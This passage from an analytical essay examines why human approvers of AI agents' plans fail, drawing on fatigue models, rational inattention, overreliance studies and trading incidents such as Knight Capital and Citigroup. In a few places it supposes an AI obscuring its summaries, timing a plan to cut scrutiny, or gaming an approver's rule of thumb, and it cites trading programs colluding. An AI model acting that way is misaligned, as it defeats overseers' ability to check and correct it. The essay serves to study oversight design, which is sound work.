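Suppose the hospital's director has a capacity of 25 and receives all 1,000 steps as separate requests. When she reaches step 640, which deletes the old records, she has a one in five chance of stopping it. If a filter sent her only 25 steps, she would be more likely to stop step 640 as long as the filter included it more than one time in five.

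This is modelling, not a study of people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says the main result follows directly from it. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

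The reviewer in Turan's model is also much better than Anthropic's testers. Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, which is below the level Turan assumes for a worn-out reviewer. Fewer prompts might have kept their catch rate near 17% instead of 5%, but would probably not have made them good reviewers. The model may fit better where the prompts are informative, as in the best of Hossain and colleagues' interfaces, because a fresh reviewer then has more skill to lose.

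### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies design and deploy agents is making people worse at overseeing them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that operators lose practice as machines take over their work, but must still step in when a machine fails, which is when they need their skill most. Someone who spends the day approving an agent's work does less of it themselves and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it, and unlike fatigue, this loss does not go away with rest.

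Their paper sets out a position and reports no experiment, but there is some evidence for this kind of loss in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall.

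Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent, confident and easy to skim, so training could produce more of these plans, which the next overseer would approve with even less thought. Mitchell and colleagues have not observed this, but they warn that it could happen without anyone intending it.

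Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan that is already running. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but don't think these would solve the problem, because a tired user must still read them. Hossain and colleagues found some support for both points, as the richer interfaces roughly halved unsafe approvals but also made the task markedly more demanding.

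Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between jobs, regular practice without AI, and asking overseers to write down their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its swapped prompt. In airport security, software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors would also make bad requests less rare, and Wolfe's evidence suggests this would help people notice the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance of their staff. Most of these remedies suit people who approve agents' work every day, and would do little for a director who has twenty minutes to judge one plan.

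## What does theory say an overloaded approver will do?

The best-known account of how overloaded people make decisions comes from Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant to a decision, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option serves them best. Simon thought that real people, with limited information, time and ability to calculate, settle on a result that would be good enough, which he called an aspiration level. Then they look at options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. He later named this satisficing, and in 1957 he named the wider theory bounded rationality.

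One of his examples is a man selling a house who would accept $15,000. He takes the first offer of at least that much, although a later buyer might have paid $25,000. This is sensible if he has to answer each offer before the next one arrives.

The hospital's director is in a similar position, because she has one plan and no others to compare it with. Her aspiration level might be that the plan stays within budget, comes from a system that has worked before, and includes a check on the allergy records. The plan meets all three conditions, so a satisficing director approves it, even though it deletes the old records before the check. Her aspiration level can only cover features she can see in twenty minutes.

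The standard may also drop when the options are hard to judge. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin asked people to choose among sums of money written as arithmetic problems. Most people searched until they found an amount that was good enough, and they settled for less when the arithmetic was harder.

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that a new computer system or department lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more of the information that others used to handle than it sends out. The hospital's agent may have saved the technical staff a great deal of reading, but the director never read technical manuals, so for her it has only added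 100,000 words.

### Choosing how much to read

Simon's account suggests that the director will probably stop reading early, but it doesn't predict when. Rational inattention, a later theory, predicts the stopping point. Christopher Sims set it out in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), which assumes that people can act on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a slow telephone line.

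The theory measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. If a plan is as likely to be bad as good, learning which it is takes one bit. If only 1% of such plans are bad, the uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits, because the director could guess "good" and be right 99 times in 100. Sims (2006) calls the expected reduction in uncertainty mutual information.

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay assume that learning carries a penalty proportional to the uncertainty it removes, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a person would have to ask. Michael Woodford, who applied the theory to managers deciding whether to change a price, interprets this penalty as the value of the manager's attention for other tasks. The director's penalty for reading the same plan would therefore be larger on a day when the emergency department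 was overflowing.

The person then chooses what to learn about and how much. She weighs how much the information might improve her decision against the effort of learning it, and she may decide to learn nothing. Matějka and McKay also prove that she should never spend effort on information that could not change her decision. A director who has already found the misplaced deletion and decided to refuse the plan gains nothing by looking for a second reason.

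Suppose that approving a good plan is worth 1 to the director, approving a bad one costs her 10, and rejecting any plan is worth 0. Let q be the chance, as she sees it, that the plan is bad, and c the cost of one unit of information. (The formulas use natural logarithms, which makes one unit equal to about 1.44 yes-or-no questions.) Matějka and McKay's equations then imply that she should approve without reading whenever

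(1 − q)e^(−1/c) + q e^(10/c) ≤ 1

The first exponential comes from rejecting a good plan being worse than approving it by 1, and the second from rejecting a bad plan being better by 10. As long as their weighted average is at most 1, it is not worth investigating whether to reject the plan.

With c = 5, the condition holds when q is below about 2.8%. With c = 1, it holds only when q is below about 0.003%, or one bad plan in 35,000. Approving a plan unread when it has a 1% chance of being bad carries an expected loss of 0.1. Finding out for certain whether the plan is bad takes 0.056 units of information. This costs 0.28 if c is 5, which is more than the expected loss, and 0.056 if c is 1, which is less.

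When c is 5, the director should also reject plans without reading them if q is above about 20%. Between 2.8% and 20%, she reads a little and makes some mistakes. The table shows what she would do with 1,000 plans as the AI improves, if her estimate of q is correct.

| Bad plans submitted | Plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of bad plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 306 | 8 | 94% |
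| 100 | 589 | 16 | 84% |
| 50 | 873 | 24 | 52% |
| 30 | 986 | 27 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0% |

As the AI improves from 150 bad plans in 1,000 to 30, the number of bad plans the director approves more than triples. Whatever the AI's quality, she reads only until the chance that an approved plan is bad falls to 2.8%. She approves more of a better AI's plans, and 2.8% of those are still bad, so more bad plans get through. Once the AI's own error rate falls below 2.8%, she has no reason to read.

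This is not careless under the model, because the director in the fourth row approves 959 good plans, compared with 573 in the second, in exchange for eleven more bad ones. But the figure of 10 is her own estimate of the harm. Patients whose allergy records disappear might put it much higher, and each bad plan harms them as much as it would have when bad plans were common.

The model also depends on her estimate of q being right. If she believes that 1% of plans are bad when the true figure is 5%, she signs all of them unread and approves fifty bad plans in every thousand. Because she no longer reads the plans, she cannot correct her estimate until something visibly goes wrong.

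### How far to trust the thresholds

Matějka and McKay point out that raising the stakes has the same effect as making information easier to process, so people should read more when more depends on the answer. Their formula takes this to an implausible extreme. If a bad plan meant a loss of 100 for the director instead of 10, with c still at 5, she would have to read something unless the chance of a bad plan were below about one in 2.7 billion.

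The formula goes wrong here because it implies that unlikely faults take very little effort to rule out, which is unrealistic for a single long document. The director would need about seven hours to read the hospital's plan whether the chance of a fault was one in ten or one in a million. Suppose instead that a full reading has a fixed cost of 0.3 and always reveals whether the plan is bad. She should then approve the plan unread when q is below 3%, or below 0.3% if a bad plan costs 100. There is still a threshold, but it now falls in proportion as the stakes rise.

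In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020), Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues show that Matějka and McKay's choice formula depends on how they measure the effort of paying attention, and that other measures produce other patterns of choice. The figures of 2.8% and 0.003% are therefore illustrations. The prediction that a careful person will sign some plans unread, and more as the AI improves, holds for both measures of effort.

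### The right to decide and the power to decide

In this model the plan's author has no interests of their own. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole add such interests in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little real control over it, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose.

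In their model, a superior and a subordinate consider several possible projects, some of them disastrous. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. By spending effort, she learns the truth about all the projects with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. If she finds out, she chooses her own favourite. If only he finds out, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. She approves his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and choosing blindly might be disastrous. She spends effort on learning up to the point where

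(1 − αe)B = the cost of a little more effort

The left side is what she gains by knowing the truth instead of relying on the subordinate. Suppose B is 100 and he always knows which project he prefers, so e is 1. She then gains 40 if α is 0.6 but only 5 if α is 0.95. An AI that is more capable and closer to its principal's wishes therefore gives her less reason to check its work, and it gains real authority even though she keeps the right to refuse.

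Overload has the same effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with more subordinates checks each one less because each becomes harder to attend to. They conclude that a firm does best with a somewhat overloaded superior, because subordinates look harder for good projects when she is less likely to overrule them. If an AI agent put the same effort into every plan, however likely the director was to change it, she would lose control without gaining this benefit.

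Urgency also reduces checking. In another version of the model, a project earns money for a limited time, and the superior loses some of that income while she investigates. If future income counts as much as present income, she should sign at once when α / (1 − α) is at least hT, where T is how long the project would earn money and h is her chance per hour, at the start, of learning the truth. With α at 0.9 and h at one in seven, she should sign immediately if the project would last less than 63 hours. A records system lasts for years, so by this reasoning the director should take the time to check, unless the window for switching really does close in twenty minutes.

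A subordinate can also create time pressure on purpose. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that someone with a project the superior would dislike might hold it back until time is short, because she will then check it less. She should therefore be more suspicious of late proposals. If the hospital's agent finished its plan on Monday but sent it for approval twenty minutes before the switch on Friday, the delay alone would be a reason to look more closely.

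The subordinate's interests also affect how clearly he explains himself. He benefits from making it easier for the superior to investigate only if he expects to gain more from her choice than from getting his own way. A subordinate who always knows which project he prefers will therefore want her to stay uninformed, unless their interests coincide almost perfectly. Similarly, if a director asks an AI to summarise its own plan, an intent-aligned AI has reason to make the summary easy to check, while an AI with different aims has reason to make it hard.

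The rubber-stamping result assumes, however, that every serious project is at least as good for the superior as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the projects would do harm, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate shows, with information she can verify without effort, that the proposal isn't that one. The director doesn't need to understand the migration to ask for proof that an untouched copy of the old records will exist after step 640.

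Overload causes trouble even among people who want the same thing. *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention* (Geanakoplos and Milgrom, 1991) leaves out conflicts of interest. Its managers choose what to know as well as what to do, and they may be unable to understand subtle messages. A hospital that accepted this view would decide in advance which facts its director should have, instead of sending her everything and leaving her to choose. It would also avoid relying on her to notice that two ordinary-looking steps in a plan are in the wrong order.

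### Do people check more when checking is cheap?

All these theories except Simon's predict that people will check more when checking takes less effort or matters more. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this prediction in five studies with 731 participants in total, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

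Earlier experiments had mostly found that people overrely on an AI just as much when it explains its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in those experiments had not saved people any work. In a reading-comprehension test, for example, reading the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

The maze results supported these predictions. When the maze was easy, people overrelied on the AI equally with and without an explanation. When it was harder, an explanation reduced overreliance because it made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did a larger payment for correct answers. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to follow and when the task was hard.

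The experiment matches the theory well, but a maze is a favorable setting for it because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. The director has no equally quick way to check a plan of 1,000 steps, and an explanation that is easy to read may still be hard to verify.

Later studies have examined related questions in other settings, without repeating the maze experiment, and their results are less encouraging. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with chatbots. Some participants who trusted chatbots accepted answers without checking them, although fact-checking tools were available. Others checked by asking the same chatbot that had given the answer. People also agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong. A simple theory in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit doesn't predict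 that friendliness would matter.

Explanations can also persuade people instead of helping them check. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the AI explained why its suggestion was better than an alternative the person might have chosen. Participants overrelied on the AI about as much as those who received ordinary explanations, even when they had made their own decision first, a step that had reduced overreliance in earlier research. The researchers suggest that an argument against a person's own choice was more convincing and so cancelled the benefit of deciding first.

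People also take cues from one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which people are more likely to use AI output unchecked if they see others doing so. Making checks easier did not, by itself, reduce the harm from overreliance, because others' behaviour still influenced people. When people could see others checking, nearly everyone began to check. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, and nobody has yet fitted it to data from real offices.

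A more forceful approach is to make people think before they see the AI's reasoning. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for instance by making people wait for the AI's explanation. This reduced overreliance, but according to Vasconcelos and colleagues it also made people less willing to accept the AI's correct answers. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests a hospital would have trouble keeping such a design in use.

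### The objection from rules of thumb

Simon would not have accepted rational inattention as an account of how people think. His *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguishes two ways to judge whether a choice is rational. Economists usually ask whether it is the best choice for the person's goals, while psychologists ask whether the person reached it by a sensible process. Rational inattention takes the effort of thinking into account but still assumes that people make the best choice.

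The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer takes the same objection further, arguing that deciding exactly how much to learn can be harder than the original decision. To apply the approve-unread formula, the director would need to know, before reading, how likely the plan is to be bad and how much time and attention each piece of information would take. Gigerenzer says people instead use simple rules, which work because they suit the situations where people use them.

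Such rules can be accurate. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared several methods on twenty prediction problems, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. One rule was to go through the clues from most to least useful and choose based on the first one that distinguished the two options. On new cases it was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that used about three times as many clues.

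The director might use a rule of this kind and first ask whether any step destroys something the hospital cannot get back. If one does, she could look for a completed check before it and refuse the plan if there is none. That would catch the fault at step 640 with a fraction of the reading. But the rule works only because she has picked the right clue, and an AI that learned what she looks for could write plans that pass her test and fail elsewhere.

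Economists' standard reply, which Friedman made famous, is that a theory can predict well even if people don't consciously do its calculations, just as a good billiards player can make shots without knowing the equations of physics. The question is then which predictions still hold if the director follows rules of thumb.

The link between a good record and less reading holds up well, because busy people who follow a simple rule like "Approve it, because the last fifty were fine" read less, just as they would under the formula. The distinction between formal and real authority also holds up, because a director who cannot judge a plan leaves the decision to its author, whatever reasoning she uses. The claim that easier checking helps holds up less well. The maze experiments support it, but the later studies show that people may not use a check even when it is easy.

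The least certain prediction is that people will read more when the stakes rise. People in the maze experiment did check more for a larger payment, but a rule based on past success doesn't account for what happens if this plan is the exception. A director following the formula would slow down on learning that the plan deletes every old record, but one who approves because the last fifty plans were fine may not.

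## What did financial markets do when trading became too fast for people?

Trading became too fast for people years before AI agents began writing plans. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, a 2013 consultation by the US futures regulator, describes a shift from trading centred on people to highly automated and interconnected systems. Traders still make many decisions, but at the fastest firms nobody approves individual orders.

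Those firms practise high-frequency trading, in which programs read prices from an exchange and send, change or cancel orders within thousandths of a second or less. They usually earn very little on each trade and rely on volume. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, mention an Atlantic cable, then under construction, that would save traders five milliseconds, and a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, or more than a million trades in a second. A person needs about a second to notice a signal and react, and even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. If a person had to approve each trade, the strategy would fail even if she approved them all, because the price would have moved before she could respond.

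### Price moves that end before anyone can react

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that markets behave differently at speeds where people cannot intervene. They searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a move as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and changed by more than 0.8%, and as a spike if the same happened upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or twelve to fifteen per trading day, including one crash that lasted 25 milliseconds.

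Price moves lasting a second or longer followed a power law, as large price changes usually do, but shorter ones did not. The change appeared at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpret it as the point where people stop taking part and machines alone set the price.

One model explains the sudden moves by crowding. A program that must act in milliseconds can use only a little of the recent price history, which leaves it few strategies to choose from. If it looks at the last m price moves, there are 2^(m+1) strategies in the model. With m = 3 there are 16, so a hundred traders would average about six to a strategy and often buy or sell together. With m = 10 there are 2,048, and the same traders would seldom share one. When strategies are crowded, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders rather than its square root.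 A person reviewing the orders one at a time would find no reason to refuse any of them, because each is ordinary and the harm comes from their similarity.

Other researchers doubt that machines cause all mini flash crashes. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018) examined 5,529 from 2007 and 2008. About 60% contained a single order large enough to move the price by 0.5% on its own, which a human trader could have sent. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found that liquidity, the supply of offers to buy and sell, is the main factor. But they agree that fast trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene. A 25-millisecond crash is too short for a person to stop, whether a person or a machine started it.

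Most of these moves do little damage, because each affects a single stock and is milder than a market-wide crash. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) reports that about a dozen a day still occurred in US stocks, and that many traders had stopped tracking them because they were so common.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of a much larger crash. The CFTC regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stock markets. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The same investor had made a sale of this size before, using both manual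 trading and programs that took price into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with about twenty minutes on May 6.

Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one fourteen-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The extra volume led the investor's program to sell faster. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

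The investor's instruction was short enough to read in a few seconds, but it didn't set a lowest acceptable price. A person approving it would have had to notice that omission. Approvers can therefore miss a detail that matters to their decision because the plan leaves it out, as well as because the plan is long.

At the bottom of the fall, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, starting at 2:45:28 p.m., according to IFM (2011), a financial education body. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not execute them. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that trading resumed slightly higher and that the price rose from 1056.75 to 1097 in the next three minutes. New buy orders, many of them from other programs, had time to arrive during the halt, though five seconds is too short for a person to work out what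 has happened. The timing is consistent with the halt having helped, but prices might have recovered without it, and we can't tell from one crash.

The halt covered only the futures. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual stocks had set their systems to pause after sharp price moves, and without those firms some shares traded for a penny. The overall fall was too small to trigger the market-wide halt for stocks. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m., but they did not cancel sales at half price.

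The official account remains contested. CME Group questioned how much the single large sale was to blame. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, with placing deceptive orders that had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong there on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new code in the program that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new kind of order activated it.

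Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders for the same 212 customer requests, making 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, which would come to some $200 million in the hospital director's twenty minutes.

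Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the order program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by making the messages part of its monitoring. The emails would have taken minutes to read, so the staff were not short of attention in the way the director is, but Knight had not told them that the messages mattered.

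Soon after trading began, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not linked that limit to the system that sent orders. Its main risk screen depended entirely on someone watching it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the order program, so its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

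Knight's controls on incoming customer orders could not have helped, because the 212 requests were legitimate. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a check would have shown that the 212 requests had produced millions of orders.

An earlier certification had not helped either. US rules require a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its risk controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake.

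### A trader and 711 warnings

At Citigroup, a person did have to approve the trade. Two British regulators fined the bank's London-based broker in 2024, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the events of 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, almost minute by minute.

At 8:54 a.m. a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of stocks traded together, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader then checked one figure on the screen, which showed the expected minus 58,000,000. The figure was wrong because a data feed had failed and the software had multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct total.

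At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. Reading all 711 would have taken about an hour at five seconds each. The most useful warning concerned the total value of the basket, but because the feed had failed, it showed only that the system could not find the figure.

A second window then prompted the trader to confirm the total, now about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked OK. The window was short and showed the one number that mattered, so its length cannot explain the click. The FCA does not say what the trader was thinking, but the first screen had just shown a reassuring figure, and the trader may also have been used to clicking through warnings.

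Traders could override the trading software's soft blocks but not its hard blocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings and criticises Citigroup for showing both kinds in one window that traders could easily click through. The table follows the basket through the bank's systems, using the FCA's figures.

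| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | none | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248bn | $196bn |
| Trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms the total | none | $196bn |
| Trading system rejects orders on arrival | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163bn | about $25bn |

The two requests for confirmation stopped none of the basket. Automatic controls stopped about 94% of it by value, and the trading program spread the remaining orders over the whole day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion by 9:10, when the trader cancelled the rest. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

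The trader, rather than the monitoring staff, discovered the mistake. At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. The usual monitoring team was on leave. Its stand-ins did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and while prices fell they were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts it should have shown. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation.

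Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London-based desk had no such limit. The FCA concluded that this limit alone would have prevented the incident. The basket was 111 times the limit, which would have worked without anyone having to read anything.

The PRA also describes an earlier case in which Citigroup's staff handled alerts in sequence because the software did not rank them by size or urgency. In May 2018 a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

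### What took the place of approval

Regulators responded to these failures by requiring limits that act before an order reaches the market, powers to stop trading, and human approval of the trading program itself. They did not ask people to look at more orders.

In the United States, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these limits itself, so a customer cannot raise them. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the firm's $12 million penalty was the first under it (SEC, 2013). Before the failure, Knight's staff had reviewed their controls for compliance, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order program itself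 went wrong.

Exchanges also gained more ways to stop trading. US stock exchanges now pause a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for fifteen seconds, and they stop the whole market for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% before the last part of the day. They used the market-wide halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose shares had stopped trading.

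A kill switch lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. The EU has required one since January 2018 under RTS 6, a technical standard for firms that use trading algorithms. RTS 6 also requires a strategy to switch itself off after a set number of repeated trades and stay off until a member of staff turns it on again, a rule that closely fits Knight's case.

RTS 6 keeps human approval but moves it earlier. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new or substantially changed algorithm before the firm uses it. The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market, then launch it with limits on, for example, the number and value of its orders. It must also check every year that its systems can handle twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. The approver has days or weeks instead of milliseconds, and can rely on test results instead of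 predicting each order.

Testing can also miss failures. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them, so each system could pass even if they failed in combination.

People also need to review limits from time to time. Citigroup had a control that suspended a stock when its price moved by 5% after an order arrived. In March 2020 the bank widened this to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the crash of May 2022. The bank's hard limit of $2 billion for a single stock was also too high to be effective, and it cut the limit to $250 million within days of the crash. A limit that is too low blocks legitimate trades, which gives staff a reason to raise it. The notices do not cover how often Citigroup's new limits stopped trades that should have gone ahead.

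### AI agents as traders

Financial regulators have begun to apply the same thinking to AI agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, lists among the risks for brokers agents that act without human validation and approval and agents that exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to restrict what agents can do. It does not say how many requests that person could handle, the question raised by Citigroup's 711 warnings.

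In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model could learn that it profits in periods of market stress and act to make them more likely, without anyone intending it to. Approval might not reveal this problem. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar in simulated markets. Trading programs that learned from their own profits came to behave like a cartel without communicating or agreeing to do so. There would have been no obvious reason for a manager to reject one of these programs or for a limit to block its orders. Nobody has shown that AI traders collude this way in real markets.

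### Where the comparison with a plan breaks down

Markets can replace approval with limits partly because an order reduces to a few numbers. A computer can compare its price, its quantity and the firm's total exposure with thresholds in microseconds. Some consequences of the hospital's plan can also be counted, such as the hours the system will be offline, but not whether a nurse on the night shift will be able to find a drug chart. No simple limit on quantity would catch the fault in the plan, because it lies in the sequence of two steps. A limit on AI agents could forbid deletion before a check, but only if somebody thought of that rule in advance.

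Markets also benefit from repetition. A trading desk sends so many orders that it knows roughly what a normal one looks like, and it can adjust a limit that proves too tight. The hospital moves its records only once, so if it borrowed any thresholds that other hospitals had published from their migrations, it would have no experience of its own to test them against.

Exchanges can also step in from outside by halting everyone's trading and cancelling some trades afterwards. After Knight's failure, however, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore most of the loss. The hospital has no similar outside body that can stop its agent or reverse changes to its records. Market losses are also mostly financial, so a fine or payment can at least partly make up for them. Compensation does not undo the harm if a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin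 because the new system lost the allergy record.

Stopping is also safer for an exchange than for the hospital. When an exchange halts trading, the shares stay with their owners and the orders can wait. A migration stopped halfway might leave some wards on the old system and some on the new, with neither holding complete records. If the director pressed a kill switch at step 650, the agent would have deleted the old records but not yet checked the new ones. Citigroup's trader could limit the damage because the program was selling slowly and the bank could buy the shares back at a loss. For the hospital, a kill switch is useful mainly before step 640, and only if someone knows by then that there is a reason to press it.

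## When is a short summary enough to decide a long plan?

A summary is enough if the principal would give the same answer after reading it as after reading the whole plan. A summary of the hospital's plan could be enough even if it left out 99% of the words, but not if it left out a line that would change the principal's answer.

A single plan cannot show whether an agent summarises well. An agent that began every summary with "nothing here needs your attention" would match the director's own answer on every plan she would have approved anyway. The test therefore has to cover many plans, and it has to count some mistakes as worse than others. The loss from a way of summarising is the expected cost of the decisions that come out differently. With the director's earlier payoffs (1 for approving a good plan, −10 for approving a bad one and 0 for refusing), the loss per plan is

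10 × (share of plans wrongly approved) + 1 × (share of plans wrongly refused)

where "wrongly" means differently from how she would have decided after reading everything.

Suppose a reviewer would refuse ten plans in a hundred after reading them all in full. Approving one of those ten counts as a loss of 10, and refusing one of the ninety good plans counts as a loss of 1. Working from summaries, she approves two of the ten bad plans and refuses five of the good ones, so her average loss is (2 × 10 + 5 × 1) / 100, or 0.25 per plan. Without reading anything, she would lose 1 per plan by approving everything or 0.9 by refusing everything. If the time and attention a full reading takes count as a loss of 0.3, summaries are better only if reading one counts as a loss of less than 0.05.

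The director can also approve a plan with changes, so her reasons matter as well as her decision. If a summary led her to refuse the migration because of its budget, the agent might cut the budget and resubmit a plan that still deletes the old records too early.

### Sufficient statistics and tolerable errors

Statisticians have a similar idea, the sufficient statistic. A figure calculated from data is sufficient for an unknown quantity if, once someone knows the figure, the rest of the data adds no information about that quantity. For example, if a person tosses a bent coin 1,000 times, the number of heads is all anyone needs to estimate the coin's chance of landing heads. That number takes about ten bits to send, while the full record of tosses takes up to 1,000.

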